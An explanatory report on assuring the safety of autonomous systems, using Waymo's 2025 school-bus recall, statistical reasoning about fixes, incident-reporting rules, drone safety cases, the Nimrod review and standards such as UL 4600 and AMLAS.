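American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Some Waymo cars began breaking this rule after a software update dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then treated the car as being in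 the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo doesn't say whether it had retrained a network, but the fault shows how a change to one part of a driving system can make an older part dangerous.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

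On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Washington Times reports that on 20 November, Austin's school district complained of 19 illegal passes of school buses, five of them after Waymo had told the district about a software update. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

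Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The recall required no further work on the cars, which had all received the fix more than three weeks earlier.

The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). One of them, the pass on 12 January, followed a remote agent's wrong answer, so it seems to have had a different cause from the fault that led to the recall. A fix can therefore remove the fault it was written for without ending the violations.

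On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. The query could lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

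Readers can infer little from the word "majority" about how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before 17 November, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 80% of the incidents since mid-September would have come after the fix. If 55% came after it, the rate fell by about 70%, and if 90% came after it, the rate more than doubled. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

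In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo's cars are far worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, so a fair comparison needs to account for how many stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo should publish that number for its own cars.

### Evidence that a fix works

Before release, engineers can replay the recorded violations in simulation. The old software has to fail in the replay, or a pass by the new software won't show that the fix worked. They should then vary the bus's position, placing it ahead, oncoming or across a junction as in Atlanta, and repeat some of the tests on a track with a real bus. They also need to check that the fix doesn't make cars block priority vehicles, which Waymo's feature was meant to prevent. A careless fix could leave a car standing in front of an ambulance. Waymo reported "successful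 validation" of its fix but did not describe the validation in the recall report.

A staged release could not have established whether the fix worked. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, in which its cars drove about 14 million miles. If the first stage of a release covers 5% of the fleet's miles, such a fault would produce about one citation every 12 weeks in that stage. Two weeks without a citation would therefore have been likely even if the fix did nothing.

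Counting encounters with stopped buses is more informative than counting miles. Suppose the faulty version passed one stopped bus in 1,000, and the fix must reduce this to one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 30,000 encounters without a violation. If each car meets one stopped bus per school day, 150 cars would need 200 school days, longer than a normal school year, while 3,000 cars would need ten.

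When a fault is rare, most of the road evidence about its fix comes after the whole fleet has the fix. It was reasonable for Waymo to release its fix quickly, because cars with the known fault were already on the road. A certifier should still have wanted to see the replay and track results before the release, and a stated number of new violations that would trigger restrictions.

### Who may stop the fleet

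The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. This would have narrowed the cars' operating domain, which NHTSA defines to include time-of-day restrictions. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

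Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving twice in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The first restriction followed six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and it lasted until the company had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it had found and addressed the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

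The freeway case shows that a company can quickly withdraw a fleet from part of its operating domain. It also shows the risk of resuming too soon, since the first remedy did not stop cars entering construction zones by a different route. In both cases the company's own committees made the decision, and the company would lose revenue by stopping. European authorities can withdraw a vehicle's type approval, and aviation authorities can ground an aircraft type. Whoever holds this power, it would be better to agree before an incident on when to use it. The agreement could also specify when a company must return to an older version, although that version may lack fixes for other faults.

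### Old miles and new software

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not reveal a fault introduced in an August software release. An older version's driving record is evidence about a new version only to the extent that the two are similar.

Suppose version A of a driving system has covered 10 million miles without a harmful event, and its replacement, version B, has covered 1 million. By the 3/n rule, B's record alone gives an upper bound of 3 events per million miles. Now suppose engineers can show that B's event rate is at most k times A's. If B's rate is λ per million miles, A's must be at least λ/k, so the chance of both clean records is at most:

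e^(−λ(1 + 10/k))

Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives:

upper bound for B = 3 / (1 + 10/k)

| What engineers can show about B | k | Upper bound, events per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than A | 1 | 0.27 |
| At most twice as bad | 2 | 0.5 |
| At most five times as bad | 5 | 1.0 |
| At most ten times as bad | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | No limit | 3.0 |

The same 11 million miles support claims that differ by a factor of 11. Doubt about k also reduces the confidence. If there is a 5% chance that B is more than twice as bad as A, confidence in the bound of 0.5 falls to about 90%.

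Agreement between the outputs of versions A and B is weak evidence for a low k. B could make the same decision as A 99.99% of the time and still crash far more often, if the decisions that differ are made when a child is in the road.

Engineers might instead show that B behaves differently only near school buses, on 1% of its miles. This alone doesn't lower the bound of 3, because B has driven only 10,000 miles near them and all the remaining risk could lie there. But engineers would then know where to test. Driving 100,000 miles near school buses without an event would lower the bound to about 0.3, which would otherwise take 10 million ordinary miles.

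### Warning signs before harm

Harmful events are usually too rare to give early warning, so operators need to watch for more frequent signs of trouble:

- hard braking and near misses
- outputs that a run-time monitor rejects
- disagreement between two sensors
- requests for remote help
- growing errors in a demand forecast
- grid settings that need correction before use

Suppose a monitor normally rejects 1% of a drone's 10,000 daily outputs, or about 100 a day. Chance alone would move that number by about 10 either way. If a scratched lens raises the rate to 1.5%, the number rises to about 150, and the operator can notice on the first day. In practice, rejections come in clusters, so normal days vary more than this, and the operator should set the alarm level from past records.

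None of these signs is certain to appear. Waymo's cars had already stopped for the buses, so tracking how well they detected buses might have shown nothing unusual. The violations themselves were the clearest sign. Waymo's field monitoring found the first known one, and outsiders found many others because Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, according to School Transportation News. A district without cameras would probably have missed most of them.

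### Who has to report what

Reporting duties determine which of these signs reach a regulator:

| Setting | What must be reported | Deadline | What may go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, US | Crashes above a set severity | Five days for the most serious, monthly for others | Traffic violations without a crash |
| Aircraft, EU | Events that could endanger an aircraft, including near misses | 72 hours | Most incidents with low-risk drones |
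| Small drones, US | Serious injuries, or damage above $500 to other property | Ten days | Near misses |
| Classed marine craft | Damage that may affect the craft's class | Promptly | Recognition errors that cause no damage |
| Power grids, North America | Major disturbances and losses of supply | From one hour to the next working day, depending on the event | Bad advice that staff rejected |

After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The crash-reporting order did not cover cases where a car passed a school bus without hitting anybody.

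The UN driving rules require monitoring and reporting after approval. For grids, the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days. An underwater robot that has no class certificate and doesn't legally count as a vessel may have no routine reporting duty.

European aviation's reporting system seems the best model for the other settings because it collects near misses as well as accidents. Its main drawback is the volume of reports, which companies could reduce by sending routine events as monthly totals. Each total should come with the software version and the number of relevant encounters, such as encounters with stopped school buses. With that information for Waymo, outsiders could calculate whether the November fix had reduced the rate of violations.

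## How a safety case combines the evidence

Incident reports, test results and proofs are each only partial evidence of whether a machine is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that combines them to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN driving rules will require one from car makers, and British nuclear sites must already have one. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the idea to industrial disasters, including the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

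### A drone over a road

Suppose a company wants to use a drone to inspect a bridge while traffic passes on the road below. A neural network looks for obstacles in the camera image, and a laser range sensor looks for them separately. The top claim of the safety case is that the drone is acceptably safe while it inspects this bridge.

That claim means little without its context. The case has to name the drone, the software version, the bridge, the permitted wind and light, and the meaning of "acceptably safe", which here is at most 10 falls per million flight hours. The company then divides the top claim into sub-claims that it can support with evidence:

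| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows every way the drone could hurt people on the road | Hazard analysis, accident records of similar drones | A past accident of a kind missing from the list |
| The drone avoids the bridge and its cables | Detection tests in each condition, flights at a disused bridge | The disused bridge had no thin cables |
| If a motor fails, the drone comes down slowly | Parachute tests | The parachute needs 30 metres to open and the bridge is 15 metres high |
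| The drone in use matches the one the engineers tested | Version records, tests on the drone's own computer | An update after the tests |
| The crew keeps to the permitted conditions | Training records, flight logs | Logs of flights in fog |

Engineers use "rebuttal" for a doubt that directly contradicts a claim, such as a record of the drone hitting a cable. An undercutting doubt removes the reason to believe a claim without showing that it is false. The drone may well avoid cables, but the tests at the disused bridge give no reason to believe it does, because that bridge has no cables.

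Hawkins wants developers to look for both kinds of doubt at every step of the argument instead of leaving them to a reviewer at the end. In his example, the safety case for an insulin pump starts with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps reveals a fourth, allergic reactions to the pump's materials. A developer who finds a doubt can disprove it, change the machine or the argument, give reasons to trust the disputed evidence, add an operating procedure, or monitor for the problem in service. For the parachute, the company could close the road during the flight.

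Hawkins also separates claims about the machine from claims about the evidence, such as the claim that the people who labelled the images were competent. Mixing the two kinds of claim tends to produce a long document in which readers can't find the main argument.

### From a hazard to a requirement on a network

Engineers often look for hazards with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry. A team takes each flow in the system and applies guide words to it, such as "no", "wrong" and "too late". In the drone, one flow runs from the obstacle detector to the software that plans the path. "No value" could mean that the network misses a cable, "wrong value" that it places the cable two metres too far away, and "too late" that it reports the cable when the drone can no longer stop. The team records the causes and consequences of each failure, and possible protections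 against it.

Dong and colleagues applied HAZOP to their simulated underwater vehicle, then linked causes to consequences in chains of events. In one chain, a misclassified object led to the vehicle getting too close to the equipment it was inspecting. They combined the chains into a fault tree, which has the harm at the top and the failures that could cause it below. The tree joins failures with OR gates, where any one failure is enough, and AND gates, where all of them have to happen together.

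A simple tree for the bridge drone, with invented figures, might look like this:

```
Drone falls                                    at most 10 per million hours
  OR  motor, battery or other failure          at most 5 per million hours
  OR  drone hits the bridge                    at most 5 per million hours
        AND  drone heads for an obstacle       once an hour
        AND  camera network misses it          ?
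        AND  range sensor misses it            ?
```

The top-level limit equals the one that SORA, the drone risk assessment, sets for flights over a city street. Since the drone heads for an obstacle once an hour, both sensors may miss the same obstacle in at most 5 of every million encounters. The engineers can then divide this limit between the network and the range sensor, much as Hawkins's stop-sign example converts missed signs per 1,000 miles into a requirement on video frames. If the network can't meet its share, they can retrain it, improve the range sensor or plan a route that points the drone at the bridge less often. Dong and colleagues expect this process to take several rounds.

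A fault tree leaves out any failure nobody thought of. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that hazard analysis is very difficult when an AI component has no full specification and its decisions are opaque. It recommends analysing the whole system, including the people in it, before analysing the AI component.

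### When both sensors miss the same obstacle

Suppose each sensor misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters (0.001 × 0.001), which is well within the limit of 5.

But fog can blind a camera and also scatter a laser beam. If 5% of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause such as fog, the result is very different:

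```
shared misses      0.05 × 0.001      =  50 per million
separate misses    (0.95 × 0.001)²   ≈   1 per million
both sensors miss                    ≈  51 per million
```

The drone's risk is now ten times its limit, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce double misses only tenfold, to about the limit, instead of the hundredfold expected if the sensors failed independently. Adding a third sensor that fails in the same fog would make almost no difference.

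Zhao and colleagues say that how to set a reliability target for each of two such channels is an open problem, because a hard case is likely to make both fail. Two networks trained on the same images would probably share more failures than a network and a laser would. The best remedy may be to avoid flying in fog, which removes the shared cause, but the safety case then needs evidence that the crew can measure visibility and will cancel flights when it is too low.

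The safety case also needs evidence that the camera network and the range sensor fail independently. To stay within the limit, the range sensor may miss at most 0.5% of the obstacles that the camera network misses. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need to collect 600 camera misses and find that the range sensor detected every one of those obstacles. If the camera network misses one obstacle per 1,000 encounters, that takes 600,000 encounters. Engineers can collect misses much faster by testing in fog, glare and rain, but they then have to know how often each condition occurs in use.

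### How safe is safe enough?

The limit of 10 falls per million hours also needs a justification, and regulators use several criteria. French railway law, as Dong and colleagues explain, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Similarly, a proposed US law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case showing that a lorry with automated driving is at least as safe as one without it, according to the standards body UL Standards & Engagement. The UN driving rules use a competent human driver as the comparison.

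British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ISO car standards require the absence of unreasonable risk, which leaves more to judgement.

A drone can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose a drone falls 10 times per million hours, while the manually flown drones it would replace fall 20 times on average and those with competent, attentive pilots fall 8 times. Propeller guards costing £500 would reduce its rate to 3. Over a working life of 5,000 hours, the guards would prevent 0.035 falls. If one fall in 20 kills somebody and the company values preventing a death at £2 million, preventing those falls is worth £3,500.

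| Criterion | Comparison | Result without guards |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the existing system | 10 falls against 20 | Pass |
| No worse than a competent human | 10 falls against 8 | Fail |
| As low as reasonably practicable | £500 cost against £3,500 benefit | Fail |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on when and why the drone falls | Open |

If the guards cost £50,000, the drone could pass the ALARP test without them and still do worse than a competent pilot. With the guards fitted, it would do better than the humans in both comparisons. But if its three remaining falls all happened in fog, an assessor could fairly call the risk unreasonable, since the company could wait for a clear day.

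Dong and colleagues favour average human performance as the criterion. It is a useful minimum, but a maker could meet it while leaving out a cheap protection, so it works better combined with ALARP. A company should also choose its criterion before it has the results, because afterwards it can usually find one that its machine meets.

### What should carry the weight

Aviation has traditionally relied most on conformity to process standards, and SAE and EUROCAE are extending this approach to neural networks. Zhao and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it with an idea from the computer scientists John Rushby and Bev Littlewood. A rigorous process is evidence that a program may have no faults. If an assessor is 90% sure of that, there is at least a 90% chance that the program will never fail because of a fault, which is a claim no feasible amount of testing could support.

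A perception network can't be perfect in this sense. Zhao and colleagues divide its error into three parts. The first remains even for the best possible classifier, because people disagree about certain images. The second arises if the chosen network design can't match that classifier, and the third if training doesn't find the best network of that design. A good process can reduce the second and third parts but not the first. Defenders of process standards can reply that the process only has to expose mistakes that tests miss, such as bad labelling instructions, while the hazard analysis deals with the remaining errors. That seems right, but it makes process one kind of evidence among several.

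Waymo makes its public case mainly with operating statistics, which measure harm directly. The main objection is that they become available only after people have faced the risk, and a software update can make them out of date. The bridge drone's safety case can't rely on them, because a company that flies 1,000 hours a year would need 300 years to complete the required 300,000 hours without a fall. Zhao and colleagues propose starting with restricted use, as with underwater vehicles. The drone could make its first flights over a closed road. This limits the harm while the operator collects evidence, although a small operator may never collect enough.

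Katz and colleagues make the best argument for formal proof, which is that it can rule out faults that simulated encounters can't. But Zhao and colleagues think that proving a network is robust around particular inputs isn't enough to justify a claim about the whole system. Supporters of proof can respond by verifying a simple braking monitor instead of the camera network. This is convincing where software can measure the danger, but it doesn't help when the network fails to recognise a crack.

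Hawkins, Adelard and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who helped develop the driverless-vehicle standard UL 4600, favour an argued case. Such a case can connect different kinds of evidence and reveal the gaps between them, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much confidence the whole case deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. A case can look stronger than it is because each of its claims is well supported. If it depends on ten independent sub-claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

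Supporters can reply that a safety case is useful even if it doesn't add the evidence up to a total, because it helps an assessor find the weakest claim. An argued case therefore seems the best framework for presenting process records, statistics and proofs as evidence, but it works only if its author is willing to reveal the weakest claim.

### The Nimrod safety case

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) questions how regulators use safety cases. Hawkins lists confirmation bias among Leveson's main criticisms. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

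The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

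People working on the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The work left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the customer and the adviser got a misleading picture of this. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with long, obscure documents, little input from the people who flew the aircraft, and audits that covered only process.

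Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, proportionate and easy to understand. The government accepted 80 of his review's 84 recommendations, according to his press statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

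Safety engineers still disagree about how much confirmation bias matters in safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept the risk as a credible objection but reject the claim that developers write safety cases only once the system is finished. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, because any assessor who depends on the maker's evidence can adopt the maker's view, whether or not the evidence is presented as a safety case.

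Independent assessment is the usual remedy, but it was not enough for the Nimrod, which already had an independent adviser. An adviser also needs access to the data. If 40% of the hazards on a list are open, an assessor who checks ten at random has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one open hazard. For the bridge drone, the assessor should have the full hazard list, the labelled test images and the logs of every flight, including those the company left out of its results.

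Explicit counter-arguments are the other main remedy. Hawkins's method makes developers look for doubts themselves and record them, and a company could also pay an outside team to try to defeat the case. It would help if the company stated in advance what evidence would make it withdraw each claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a study of driving networks that combine vision, language and action, notes that researchers are exploring language models that generate safety cases or doubts about them. These models could reveal hazards that people overlooked, but one that writes both the case and the doubts may miss the same hazard in both.

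### Standards and recent practice

Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that UL 4600, published in April 2020, is for assessing the quality of the safety argument, not for testing the vehicle. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address. The third edition added driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL says the scope also includes lightweight drones.

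A safety case can address a topic and still be weak. In an example reported by UL Standards & Engagement, a car avoids pedestrians by manoeuvring around those it has detected, or stopping if it can't manoeuvre around them. Both actions depend on detection, so the case needs a separate claim about pedestrians the car doesn't detect. UL 4600 is meant to work alongside other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for higher levels of automation and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

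The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on guidance for all industries. Their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function (such as the drone's obstacle network), conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors (such as a simple braking monitor), and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

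A new technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to add them. Its first part will contain requirements for use with existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, which covers examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detailed guidance on the network itself. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: defining the network's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, then assuring the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage has a template for the matching part of the safety case. A separate team has applied AMLAS to automatic emergency braking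 for pedestrians, and York researchers have applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system.

AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using a delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS must be combined with methods that cover the whole system. They also say that some basic questions remain open, including how to define precise safety measures for a network and how to justify its data. The published uses are evidence that engineers can follow the method, but they don't establish that it prevents accidents.

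Developers of general-purpose AI have also started to use safety cases, but inconsistently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), even leading companies often have no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. Paterson and colleagues describe a useful example of this connection, in which AMLAS was applied to an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. It emerged only after deployment that the tool could correctly detect cancer in a tissue sample but mark too little of the affected area. This new hazard led the team to re-examine the hazard analysis on which the safety case was based.
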